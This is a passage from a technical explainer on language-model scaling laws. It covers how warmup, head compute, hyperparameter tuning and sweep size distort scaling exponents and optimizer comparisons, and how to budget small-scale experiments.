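Porian and colleagues also found that shortening the warmup and tuning the hyperparameters each lowered the best loss by up to 0.5 nats per token at the smallest compute budgets, but by almost nothing at the largest. On the curve they fitted to the tuned runs, the best loss at the smallest budget is about 4.5 nats. A tuned run could reach a loss 0.5 nats higher than that with roughly a fifth of the compute.

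Part of this pattern arises because the original settings were much closer to the best ones for large models than for small ones. The fixed learning rate of 0.003 was about 4 times too low for the 5-million-parameter model and 1.25 times too high for the 901-million-parameter one. The fixed batch was 13 times too large for the smaller model and 2.5 times too small for the larger one. The small models would therefore have lost more even if models of every size were equally sensitive to these settings.

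Still, the loss of a large model does seem to rise little when its settings are far from the best. The same team varied the settings of the 901-million-parameter model around its predicted best, training it on about 14 billion tokens each time. Dividing the learning rate by 4 raised the loss by 0.019 nats, and multiplying it by 4 raised the loss by 0.048. Dividing the batch size by 4 raised the loss by 0.107, and multiplying it by 4 raised the loss by 0.070. Larger models in the sweep were also less sensitive to the learning rate than smaller ones.

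Learning-rate decay showed the opposite pattern. It lowered the loss substantially, and the benefit grew with compute, but it changed the exponent by only about 0.03. This is probably because it helped models of different sizes by similar amounts at a given budget, which lowers the whole curve of loss against model size without moving its lowest point much. So the settings that most affect a large model's quality are different from those that most affect the estimate of its best size.

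The loss curve would not have revealed the mistakes. In the uncorrected reproduction, poor settings made the loss too high, while leaving the head out of the compute count made the compute look too low. These errors nearly cancelled, so the plot of best loss against apparent compute almost matched the plot for the fully corrected runs. But a power law with a floor, fitted to the smaller budgets, predicted losses at larger budgets well only after hyperparameter tuning. Porian and colleagues suggest treating such a predictable trend as a sign that the hyperparameters are close to the best.

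### Whether learning-rate decay explains the gap

Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed a different explanation, that the learning-rate schedule made training on less text look worse than it was. The 2020 study used one cosine schedule, which lowered the learning rate over about 130 billion tokens, and took the loss of shorter runs from intermediate points. At those points the learning rate was still near its peak, so the loss was higher than with a schedule matched to the shorter run. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the loss rises noticeably when the schedule is more than 25% longer than the run, but not that this changes the best model size.

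The reproduction makes that unlikely to be the main cause. In the first three rows of the table of exponents, the best runs used at most 10 billion tokens, so their learning rate fell by less than 1.5%. Giving every run its own full decay lowered the exponent by 0.03. The tuned experiment also used losses from intermediate points of longer runs, but it reached an exponent of 0.497 with no learning-rate decay.

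Hoffmann and colleagues were closer to the answer if they meant "schedule" to include the warmup, which did matter. Porian and colleagues consider this reading but reject it, because Hoffmann and colleagues varied only the decay in their schedule experiment.

The 2022 paper's second explanation was model size. Most of its runs used models with more than 500 million parameters, while most of the 2020 runs used far smaller models, many with under 100 million. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted straight lines to the first, middle and last third of their compute range and got different slopes, so projections from very small models disagreed with projections from larger ones. This explanation has held up well. Their study did little tuning for each size and relied mostly on existing rules of thumb, but at that scale the head uses a small part of the compute and warmup is a small part of the run. Counting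 the head and training larger models probably helped their study avoid the errors that affected the earlier one.

### Pearce and Song's calculation

In the same month of 2024, Pearce and Song reached part of the same conclusion almost entirely by calculation. They used the 2022 law to simulate the 2020 study, leaving the vocabulary weights out of the parameter count, and got the exponent of 0.74 to 0.78 mentioned earlier.

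They applied the same method to another disagreement, over how fast the best loss falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls as compute to the power −0.057. Hoffmann and colleagues' data imply an exponent of −0.155 to −0.178, but this applies only to the part of the loss above an irreducible floor, and Kaplan's formula had no floor. When they left out the floor and the vocabulary weights, their simulated runs gave −0.066 to −0.069, close to Kaplan's figure. A formula with no floor fits well over a limited range of small models, which may be why Kaplan's team chose it.

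Pearce and Song also trained models of up to 4.6 million parameters under four learning-rate schemes. When they tuned the learning rate for each model, the exponent was 0.49 with a constant rate, 0.46 with one cosine decay per model, and 0.49 with a separate decay for each of six run lengths. When they used one learning rate for all models, it rose to 0.58. Even over this narrow range of sizes, failing to tune the learning rate for each model distorted the exponent more than leaving out the decay did.

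The calculation probably overstates the head's effect. In Porian and colleagues' runs with tuned settings, leaving out the head and using the long warmup together gave an exponent of 0.717, less than the 0.74 to 0.78 that Pearce and Song attribute to the head alone. Pearce and Song's simulated models had as few as 790 weights in the body, compared with about 330,000 in the smallest reproduced model, and the head has the most influence at the smallest sizes. The simulation also applies the 2022 law to models far smaller than those it was fitted to, which had more than 50 million parameters. Pearce and Song's method leads to the adjusted 0.73 and not the raw 0.88 because they did not identify the warmup as a cause.

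### Limits of the reproduction

The largest budget in the reproduction was 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations, and Chinchilla used about 23,000 times as much. The estimate of 77 billion parameters, with a 95% interval of 70 to 86 billion, is therefore a long extrapolation. The interval reflects noise in the fit, not the possibility that the trend changes at larger scale.

Porian and colleagues also tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the 2022 law recommends, which could have biased the result towards that law. To check, they used intermediate losses from the sweep to estimate how much each model would have gained from settings tuned for other ratios. The estimated gain was below 0.01 nats for models above 15 million parameters with more than 10 tokens per parameter, and larger otherwise. Correcting for this gain moved the exponent by less than 0.032, away from the 2020 value.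 The check covers budgets only up to 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations and relies on interpolation for most model sizes.

Software bugs caused some text to repeat, up to 10 times in the sweep and up to 4 times in some larger OpenWebText2 runs. The main RefinedWeb runs had no repetition. The study also measures only pretraining loss, because most abilities developers care about do not appear in models this small.

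### Estimates since 2024

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues partly reconstructed the data behind the 2022 law and found that the published formula fits them poorly. The problem was in the third of the original methods, which had given an exponent of 0.46 with an implausibly narrow range of 0.454 to 0.455. The refitted constants, as Pearce and Song report them, give 0.51, which brings all three methods close to 0.5. DeepMind never released the raw results, so the refit relies on points read from published plots. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which uses the same reconstruction, there are 245 points, from models with 57 million to 16 billion parameters.

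The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) as evidence that the Chinchilla scaling law holds under sizable perturbations. The survey attributes the error in the 2020 scaling law to early, unconverged training runs. This explanation is at best incomplete, because compute-optimal runs are unconverged by definition, and the corrected experiments also used unconverged runs.

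The exponent also varies somewhat with the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.50 on web pages and 0.53 on computer code. DeepSeek found a similar exponent on its main dataset but 0.578 on OpenWebText2, where Porian and colleagues found 0.518. DeepSeek attributed the difference between its two results to the quality of the text, while Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated text, since OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens. The cause is unsettled, but all of these values are well below 0.88.

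The exponent now has less influence on the size of released models than it did in 2022. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than is compute-optimal, because it is cheaper to run. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The exponent still matters for research, as a test of whether small experiments can predict the behaviour of large models.

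Lourie and colleagues offer indirect evidence, from models of only 4 to 34 million parameters, that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.5. They built this growth rate into a scaling law by forcing its exponents for parameters and for text to be equal. The constrained law predicted the losses of larger models about as well as the free one, slightly better at 268 million parameters and worse at 67 and 134 million. This is weak evidence, because laws with quite different exponents can predict similar losses. But it counts against a 2025 survey they cite, which judged scaling laws unreliable when they come from models of 100 million parameters or fewer. Lourie and colleagues attribute that unreliability mainly to insufficient tuning.

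## What goes wrong when too few configurations are tried

Researchers usually judge a model by the best run of its sweep. The loss of that run is almost always higher than the lowest loss the model could reach. The gap shrinks as they try more configurations, at a rate that depends on γ, the effective number of hyperparameters. After a short sweep, the gap can be large enough to hide a scaling law or make the worse of two methods look better.

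### How fast the best run approaches the optimum

In the noisy quadratic model, a random run reaches a loss of y or lower with probability P = ((y − α)/(β − α))^(γ/2), where α is the best attainable loss. Call the distance β − α the spread. In a sweep of M runs, about one run belongs to the best 1/M of all configurations. The best run should therefore lie near the loss at which P equals 1/M, and solving for that loss gives

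y − α ≈ spread × M^(−2/γ)

If M points fall at random in a space of γ dimensions, the distance from the optimum to the nearest point shrinks as M^(−1/γ). Excess loss grows with the square of that distance, so it shrinks as M^(−2/γ).

Lourie and colleagues also derive the exact expected gap. The best of M runs ends above y only if all of them do, which has probability (1 − P)^M. Integrating this probability over y gives the expected gap, which is spread/(M + 1) when γ is 2 and 2 × spread/((M + 1)(M + 2)) when γ is 1. The table shows the expected gap as a share of the spread, calculated from their general formula.

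| Runs | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6.7% | 20% | 32% |
| 16 | 0.65% | 5.9% | 14% |
| 64 | 0.05% | 1.5% | 5.6% |
| 256 | 0.003% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

The paper's example starts from 100 runs at γ = 2. With the same α and β, an equally small gap takes about 14 runs at γ = 1 and about 858 at γ = 3. If γ really falls from 2 to 1 as models grow, a large model needs about a seventh as many runs as a small one to be tuned equally well.

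The derivation assumes that seeds add no noise, but in practice the lowest loss in a long sweep partly reflects a lucky seed. With Porian and colleagues' estimate of 0.002 nats of seed noise, the best of 100 equally good configurations would look about 0.005 nats better than it is. Once the gap is down to that size, further runs mostly lower the best loss through lucky seeds rather than better configurations.

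The derivation also assumes that every run lands near the optimum, where the loss is bowl-shaped. For full-length runs at 4 million parameters, Lourie and colleagues fitted the bowl to only the best 8% of runs. At that share, the chance that a sweep contains no run from this region is 72% with 4 configurations, 26% with 16, and below 1% with 64. The formula is therefore probably too optimistic for small models when a sweep has few configurations, since the rest of the search space includes runs that diverged.

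### From 4 configurations to 256

Lourie and colleagues tested how much tuning a scaling law needs by fitting laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, using sweeps of 4, 16, 64 or 256 configurations per size. They compared each law with the best runs from their whole search, including those at 67 to 268 million parameters.

With 4 configurations per model size, no law was visible. With 16, the losses were still too scattered for a reliable fit. With 64, a clear law appeared, but it predicted the larger models poorly. Only the sweep of 256 gave an accurate law.

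The expected gaps are about the right size to explain this. Suppose γ = 2 and the spread is 1.27 bits per character, the value that matched the share of good configurations at 4 million parameters. On average, the best of 16 runs then ends 0.075 bits per character above the optimum, or about 0.22 nats per token, and the best of 256 ends 0.005 bits per character above it. In about one in seven 16-run sweeps, the gap is more than twice the average, so the points are scattered as well as too high.

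The lowest losses found are also too high by different amounts at different model sizes. If γ were 1 at 134 million parameters and the spread were the same, 16 runs would leave a gap of only 0.008 bits. Trying too few configurations therefore raises the small models' losses most, which makes loss seem to improve faster with size than it does. Unsuitable settings distorted the first scaling laws in a similar way.

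Other improvements to the method mattered less for whether a law appeared, because the law was recognizable without them as long as the sweep was large. Choosing the best configuration separately for each amount of text halved the squared error on the largest model, and adding learning-rate decay cut it by 98%.

The figure of 256 applies to Lourie and colleagues' very broad search ranges. Researchers who already know roughly where the optimum lies need fewer runs. If the optimum stays inside the narrower range, halving the range in every direction that matters cuts the spread to a quarter. At γ = 2, this has about the same effect as doing four times as many runs.

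### How the worse method wins

Suppose method A can reach a loss of 3.00 nats and has a spread of 0.2, while method B can reach 2.95 and has a spread of 1.0. B is the better method but is harder to tune. If γ is 2 for both, M runs give an average best loss of 3.00 + 0.2/(M + 1) for A and 2.95 + 1.0/(M + 1) for B. The two are equal when M + 1 = 0.8/0.05 = 16, so A has the lower average best loss until each method gets more than 15 runs.

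| Runs per method | Average best loss, A | Average best loss, B | Chance that B finishes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.040 | 3.150 | 31% |
| 15 | 3.013 | 3.013 | 61% |
| 64 | 3.003 | 2.965 | 97% |
| 256 | 3.001 | 2.954 | over 99.9% |

At 15 runs the averages are equal, but B wins 61% of comparisons because most of its sweeps find a good configuration and a few do very badly. A researcher who makes the comparison once sees only one of these outcomes.

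Smaller differences take more runs to show. If B's true advantage were 0.01 nats instead of 0.05, it would take 79 runs per method for the averages to meet. Many reported differences between optimizers are about this small.

Giving both methods the same number of runs does not prevent the false ranking, since A and B had equal numbers of runs throughout. The short comparison is still useful to someone who can do only eight runs, because they will usually do better with A. But it ranks the methods wrongly by the lowest loss each can reach, which is usually what matters to a developer who plans to tune the winner properly.

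Lourie and colleagues compared Pre-Norm with Post-Norm, which was harder to tune. They tried 128 configurations of Pre-Norm at each of three sizes, and 511 of Post-Norm at 4 million parameters, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million. They judged that Post-Norm's scaling law would still improve with further tuning, even though it had about four times as many runs as Pre-Norm at the two smaller sizes.

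### How researchers tune their comparisons

Weak baselines explain many of the large gains claimed for new optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) examined AdamW settings that several optimizer papers had copied from GPT-3. For a model of 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, meaning it reached the same loss with about half the text. Several papers had claimed speedups of about that size for new optimizers. None of the alternatives the study tested was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

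Each optimizer was tuned separately by changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats. For AdamW, for example, doubling the warmup and halving the batch size lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. This 0.035-nat improvement is larger than many of the differences between optimizers.

Copying settings from one optimizer to another is also risky. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value would handicap at least one of them. Moving a single hyperparameter away from its best value often changed the ranking of the optimizers. Tuning one setting at a time, as this study did, can also miss a better combination when two settings interact.

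*Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, lists under-tuned baselines and unequal tuning budgets among the field's recurring faults. Ranganath asks authors to report the values they searched, the number of trials per optimizer and how they picked the winner. As the false-ranking example shows, a reader can't interpret a lead of 0.02 nats without knowing whether it came from 8 runs or 200.

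*Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested whether AI agents could improve on published machine-learning methods for scientific problems. Of the 20 papers it took these methods from, seven ran an explicit hyperparameter search for their baselines, three tuned them on validation data in some other way, and ten used fixed settings. When the agents could only search hyperparameters, they recovered a small fraction of the improvement they had made when they could change anything, so most of their gains did not come from tuning. The models were mostly specialised scientific ones, so tuning could account for a different share of the gains in language models.

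A more careful example is *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), a benchmark that gave every optimizer 50 or 100 trials, depending on the dataset, and reported the whole search budget. Each trial ran for 20% of the full training length, and the researchers then trained the selected configurations in full. When the best value of a setting was at the edge of the grid, they widened the grid and searched again. Ten selected values were still at an edge, so the benchmark may have missed some optima.

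Researchers comparing training methods for large models often tune each method on a small model and transfer the settings. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) compares AdamW, Lion and Sophia (an optimizer that estimates curvature) this way. The researchers tuned each optimizer separately on models with 50 million parameters, then used μP to transfer the settings to a model with 2.7 billion. This takes less compute than tuning the large model and treats the optimizers alike at the small size. The comparison is fair at the large size only if the settings transfer equally well for all three. The researchers ran extra experiments that supported this assumption.

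### Errors grow with extrapolation

Tuning errors also affect predictions for models that nobody has trained. Lourie and colleagues analyse this with a simplified scaling law, a straight line through the logarithm of loss against the logarithm of size. The predicted log loss at a larger size is then a weighted sum of the measured ones. With four equally spaced sizes and a prediction one step beyond the largest, the weights, from the smallest size to the largest, are

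−1/2, 0, 1/2, 1

A 2% error in the largest model's loss therefore moves the prediction by 2% in the same direction. A 2% error in the smallest model's loss moves it by 1% in the opposite direction, because raising the left end of the line tilts the right end down. An error in the second-smallest model's loss has no effect.

Sweeps that try too few configurations tend to produce the harmful pattern. Suppose they leave the four losses too high by 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, with the smallest model worst. These errors contribute −2%, 0%, +0.5% and +0.5% to the prediction, so it comes out 1% too low even though every measured loss was too high. The large model will therefore do worse than predicted.

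The weights grow as the prediction moves further from the measured sizes. If the four sizes are 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, one step beyond the largest is 67 million and five steps beyond is about 1.1 billion. At five steps, the weights are −1.7, −0.4, 0.9 and 2.2. If the typical random error is the same at all four sizes, the typical error in the prediction is 2.9 times as large, compared with 1.2 times at one step.

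A real scaling law also has an irreducible loss, which small models barely constrain because their losses are still far above it. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but spread far apart at larger sizes, and their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Comparing two laws extrapolated far enough therefore mostly means comparing two poor estimates of irreducible loss.

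The researchers' comparison of Pre-Norm and Post-Norm depended on whether they let the two architectures have different irreducible losses. When they did, the fitted curves crossed and Post-Norm did better in the fit at sizes beyond any they had trained, but Pre-Norm stayed ahead when they required a shared value. They chose Pre-Norm because it was better throughout the range they had measured and easier to tune.

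Larger experiments have the same problem. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimizers, in over 250 runs. They fitted a separate law for each optimizer, then refitted it many times, leaving out one training run each time. For SOAP, an optimizer that adapts its steps to each weight matrix as a whole, the estimated irreducible loss was 2.00 nats with a standard deviation of 0.23. The estimates for the five optimizers ranged from 1.80 to 2.11, so the uncertainty for SOAP alone was about as large as that range. The fitted curves still matched the measured losses closely, because a change in one constant offset a change in another.

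Volkova and colleagues get steadier results by fitting the exponents once, on AdamW. For each of the other optimizers, they fit only two numbers, one that rescales the model size and one that rescales the amount of text. But this assumes that the exponents are the same for every optimizer.

The choice of formula adds an error that more tuning cannot remove. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several scaling laws to the runs in an existing dataset that used less compute, then predicted the loss of 112 runs that used more. For runs near the best ratio of text to parameters, the standard scaling law was off by 3.5% on average, and the paper's proposed formula by 0.9%. At a loss of 2 nats, 3.5% is 0.07 nats, which is more than the true gap between A and B in the example above.

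### When an advantage reverses with size

Sweeps with too few runs can make the ranking of two methods appear to reverse as models grow. Consider A and B again, with eight runs each. At the small size, the average best loss is 3.022 for A and 3.061 for B. Now suppose that at a larger size both spreads are a quarter as wide, which is roughly the change the random search would imply between 4 and 134 million parameters if γ stayed at 2. If the attainable losses there are 2.60 for A and 2.55 for B, the average best loss from eight runs is 2.606 for A and 2.578 for B. The measured ranking has reversed, although B's attainable loss is 0.05 nats lower than A's at both sizes.

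Scaling the hyperparameters badly can also cause a reversal. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, calls it a "scaling law crossover" when one method wins below a certain scale and loses above it. Xiao's clearest example used six-layer models of widths 128 to 6,144 to compare using the same learning rate at every width with using a rate proportional to 1/width. The losses were almost the same up to a width of 1,024. Beyond that the fixed rate did worse, and the gap grew with width. QK-layernorm kept the widest fixed-rate models stable, but they still did worse than the models with the scaled rate.

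In another case, Xiao tuned a model of width 512 under μP and kept the strength of weight decay per update constant as the width grew. At small sizes this beat a simpler rule that shrank both the learning rate and the decay strength with width, but at large sizes it did worse. The larger models trained on more text, and so for more updates, and the constant decay kept their weights too small.

Xiao could not explain the third case. Normalizing the gradients before AdamW, together with a different activation function and stronger weight decay, lowered the loss of small models and made them less sensitive to the learning rate. The advantage disappeared at about 2 to 3 × 10²⁰ operations of training compute. Scaling laws fitted to five models trained with up to 4 × 10¹⁹ operations predicted that this would happen at 4 to 5 × 10²¹, more than ten times too high. Xiao had not worked out how the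 learning rate should scale with gradient normalization, so poor tuning could still be the reason the advantage disappeared.

Researchers have disagreed in the same way about Muon, an optimizer that evens out the update to each weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. Wen and colleagues found that its speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Scaling laws fitted to 16 of their runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

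Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that the hyperparameters were responsible. They derived μP rules for Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo, and scaled the weight decay per update as 1/width. With these rules, all three optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the standard parametrization, their advantage vanished quickly as the models grew.

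This is good evidence that wrong scaling can make an advantage fade, but it does not prove that it did so in Wen and colleagues' experiments. They fitted a formula for each optimizer's best settings and used it to choose the settings at 1.2 billion parameters, instead of simply reusing those from small models. They checked the formula with a full sweep at that size for AdamW, where its settings came within 0.003 nats of the best loss, but not for Muon. If the formula worked less well for Muon, their comparison would understate Muon's advantage.

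Small errors in loss matter because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that if loss scales with compute with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute. By the same calculation, the difference between a speedup of 1.1 and one of 1.4 is about 1.2% of the loss. At a loss of 3 nats, that is 0.036 nats, almost exactly what AdamW gained from the two tuning steps in Wen and colleagues' example.

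Some reversals in ranking remain after careful tuning. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trained a language model on 1.7 billion tokens with five optimizers and retuned each one at every batch size. SOAP was best at batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by up to 0.012 nats. At 2 million tokens it fell to third place, 0.021 nats behind Shampoo. Some other changes in ranking involved differences of less than 0.004 nats, close to the usual seed noise, but SOAP's fall was much larger and happened under two ways of controlling the size of the weights.

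Dang and colleagues explain it with a noisy quadratic model of the loss as a function of the weights. Optimizers that correct for curvature remove the initial error faster, but they also amplify the noise in the gradients. The amplified noise can outweigh the faster progress at small batches, but it matters less at large ones. They proved that plain gradient descent can do better at small batches and Newton's method, which corrects fully for curvature, at large ones, even when both have their best learning rate and momentum.

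This reversal depends on batch size, but it can look like an effect of model size because researchers usually train larger models with larger batches. Training length can also change the ranking. Wen and colleagues found that Muon did best at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but that SOAP overtook it on some models at 160 or more.

A difference in scaling exponents would also produce a real reversal. If both methods approach the same irreducible loss, the one with the steeper scaling law must eventually reach a lower loss. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) found steeper laws for optimizers that correct for curvature in a simplified regression problem. It leaves open whether this holds for large language models, where some evidence suggests that the advantage shrinks.

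The most direct way to check whether a crossing is real is to retune both methods on either side of it. If the crossing then disappears or moves a long way, the original settings caused at least part of it. Dang and colleagues' result passed this test for batch size. Muon's apparent decline with model size has not yet been tested as thoroughly, because that would take full sweeps of both optimizers at more than a billion parameters.

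## How to design a small-budget experiment

A researcher without the budget for full sweeps at a billion parameters has to predict a large model's loss from smaller models, and decide how many configurations to try at each size. Lourie and colleagues derived a rule for dividing the compute, but they have not yet run an experiment that follows it, so the support for it is purely mathematical.

### Dividing the compute between sizes

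A sweep of M runs overestimates the best loss at one model size by about A × M^(−2/γ), where A is proportional to the spread of losses. This error shifts the prediction for the target size by h times as much, where h is the extrapolation weight for that model size. To derive the rule, Lourie and colleagues add the absolute values of these shifts and look for the number of runs at each size that minimizes the total for a fixed amount of compute.

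At the best split, one more unit of compute must lower the total error equally at every size. Otherwise, moving compute from one size to another would help. This condition gives

M = (2 × |h| × A / (γ × λ × N))^(γ/(γ + 2))

where N is the compute per run and λ is a constant, the same at every size, that the total budget determines. The number of runs falls as runs get more expensive, but more slowly than the cost rises. If a run costs four times as much, the rule halves the number of runs when γ is 2 and cuts it by 37% when γ is 1.

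Their worked example uses four model sizes, each needing four times as much compute per run as the one below, and predicts the loss one step beyond the largest. It sets γ to 2 at the two smaller sizes and 1 at the two larger ones. Model sizes that double from 4 to 34 million parameters fit this pattern if the training text grows in proportion to the model. The table applies the example to those sizes, assuming the same spread of losses at each and a compute budget equal to about 1,000 of the smallest runs, or one run at 134 million parameters.

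| Parameters | Relative cost of a run | Extrapolation weight, ignoring sign | Runs | Share of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 million | 1 | ½ | 102 | 10% |
| 8 million | 4 | 0 | 1 | under 1% |
| 17 million | 16 | ½ | 14 | 22% |
| 34 million | 64 | 1 | 11 | 68% |

The largest size gets about 20% fewer runs than the next largest, but about 3.2 times as much compute. Trying 12 configurations at every size would use the same total compute, but the expected total error would be about 2.5 times as large. Most of the improvement over equal numbers of runs comes from the smallest model, where 90 extra runs use less compute than two runs at the largest size.

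Using a single run at 8 million parameters makes sense only if the fit is a straight line and the target is one step away. For a target of 1.1 billion parameters, five steps away, the rule gives 108, 26, 12 and 10 runs. Real scaling laws also curve, so the loss from one random configuration could badly distort the fit even for a nearby target.

A wrong guess about γ barely changes the plan but makes the prediction look much more reliable than it is. If γ is 2 at all four sizes, the rule gives 63, 1, 16 and 11 runs, which is almost unchanged at the sizes that take the most compute, but the expected error is more than five times as large.

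The rule also assumes that every run lands in the region where the loss is bowl-shaped. Lourie and colleagues fitted the bowl to the best 12% of full-length runs at 34 million parameters, so there is about a one in four chance that none of 11 runs lands there. Lowering that chance to 1% would take 36 runs and use more than twice the whole budget. In their own test, even 16 configurations per size were too few for a reliable law. The rule is therefore more useful for dividing a budget than for deciding how large the budget should be.

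Other researchers propose choosing runs one at a time instead of fixing the plan in advance. The method in *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) picks each new run by how much it should reduce the prediction error at the target size. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) extends the problem to hyperparameters that researchers must tune at every budget but that do not appear in the final law. Both approaches still need some well-tuned runs at each end of the range.

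### What a sweep costs

Tuning studies vary widely in how much compute they use. According to *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026), Li and colleagues used nearly one million GPU hours to train their 3,700 models. Porian and colleagues used 22,300 GPU hours for their entire study, though on slower chips.

Their hyperparameter sweep took 2.04 × 10²⁰ operations, about a third more than one of the scaling experiments that used its results. In hindsight, they could have reached similar settings with models of at most 57 million parameters and a simple rule for choosing β₂ from the batch size. That would have taken 1.44 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a fourteenth as many as the sweep, or less than a fifth of the compute for their one 901-million-parameter run.

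They knew this only after seeing the larger sweep. A researcher without one could get most of the saving by fitting the formulas on the smallest models, then adding larger models until the formulas predict the best settings at the next size. Porian and colleagues did something similar when they ran an extra sweep at 220 million parameters to check formulas fitted on models of up to 108 million.

Their strongest check was at 901 million parameters, where they compared the settings their formulas predicted with 12 alternatives. The predicted settings gave the lowest loss, 2.943 nats. The next best, with half the learning rate, reached 2.947, which is barely distinguishable given a sampling error of 0.002. Retuning would therefore have gained almost nothing, even after an eightfold extrapolation in model size.

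The 13 runs took about five times as much compute as the sweep they were checking. A developer with less compute could do only three runs, at the predicted learning rate and at half and twice that rate, and use the parabola to see whether the best rate has moved.

The learning-rate schedule also affects how much compute an experiment needs. A scaling experiment took 1.54 × 10²⁰ operations with a constant rate and 2.99 × 10²⁰ with cosine decay, because one long constant-rate run gives a valid loss for every shorter budget, while cosine decay needs a separate run for each. Lourie and colleagues' method of decaying from saved checkpoints is a compromise that gives losses after decay at eight budgets without eight full runs.

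### A trial on where to place normalization

Lourie and colleagues tried their wider approach on whether Transformers should use Post-Norm or Pre-Norm, a question that took the field nearly three years to settle. The original 2017 Transformer used Post-Norm, which is delicate to train. Researchers introduced Pre-Norm in 2018, but a 2019 comparison still found Post-Norm better for translation with plenty of data. Most researchers accepted Pre-Norm only after a theoretical analysis in 2020.

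They trained both architectures at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, and tried about four times as many configurations for Post-Norm as for Pre-Norm at the two smaller sizes. The first 128 Post-Norm configurations at each size matched the Pre-Norm ones except for the position of the normalization, so luck in the two searches affected the comparison less. By their formula, the whole trial used about as much compute as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters, and the runs at 134 million accounted for 86% of it.

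They used four diagnostics, each of which tests an assumption behind small experiments.

**Have we tuned enough?** If a random search has come close to the best configuration, its lowest losses should follow the noisy quadratic distribution. Pre-Norm and Post-Norm both passed this test, but Post-Norm's losses followed the distribution over a smaller share of runs. At 134 million parameters, the researchers fitted the distribution to the best 50% of Pre-Norm runs and the best 10% of Post-Norm runs. The test is weak for the small Pre-Norm models, because the best 8% of 128 runs is only about ten, and a distribution with four adjustable numbers will fit almost any ten points.

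Larger models should have more configurations near their best loss. This was clearly true for Pre-Norm models but only slightly true for Post-Norm models, whose loss distribution still had a second peak at a worse value. Settings from a small model are therefore less likely to work on a large one with Post-Norm than with Pre-Norm.

Loss still tracked ability, since accuracy followed the same curve against loss for both architectures. This check only works with tests that small models can partly pass, such as ARC Easy.

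**Does a scaling law appear?** Scaling laws fitted to the 4- and 34-million-parameter models gave excellent predictions of the losses at 134 million parameters for Pre-Norm and reasonable ones for Post-Norm.

Pre-Norm reached lower losses throughout the measured range. Beyond that range, the predicted ranking depended on whether the two fitted scaling laws shared an irreducible loss. If they did, Pre-Norm's predicted lead grew with compute.

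The two architectures could plausibly share an irreducible loss if it mostly reflects how unpredictable the text is, since the text was the same for both. But the fitted value also absorbs errors in the rest of the formula, and those errors can differ between architectures. The fits therefore can't show which architecture would have the lower loss far beyond 134 million parameters.

The trial is encouraging, but Lourie and colleagues already knew the accepted answer, and several of their judgements, such as how close a fit had to be, were open to interpretation. A harder test would be to publish a prediction about an unsettled question and then train the large models to check it. The trial also did not follow the allocation rule, because it used many runs at the largest size to check the scaling laws.

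### When equal loss means equal ability

Judging small models by loss works only if loss predicts what the models can do. The main evidence comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025), which compares more than 6,000 checkpoints, including Llama models and Mamba models, which have a very different design that doesn't use attention. The paper plots each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions.

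When the training data were the same, the points fell close to one curve. Model size, context length and optimizer settings barely moved the curve, and changing the architecture or tokenizer moved it only a little. Changing the training data moved it substantially, and even removing duplicates from one dataset shifted it slightly.

Questions about training data are hard to settle with small experiments. If a developer replaces some web pages with computer code, the loss may rise on one kind of text and fall on another, and neither change shows how well the model will answer questions. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) describes two series of models trained on very different mixes of the same sources. Their scores on various tasks differed even when their losses were equal.

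The alternative is to test abilities directly, but small models score near chance on many tests, and scores can change erratically as models grow. Lourie and colleagues found in earlier work that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. They consider the restriction to fixed data perhaps the most important limit of their method.

Loss can still predict task performance when the data changes. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of several sizes, trained with several strategies for expanding the data, all fell on one curve relating loss to task performance. For tasks that small models can't do, such as maths problems and programming, the researchers measured how well a model predicted the right answer instead of how often it gave one. Developers can check whether a few small models also fall on one curve before relying on loss to compare data.

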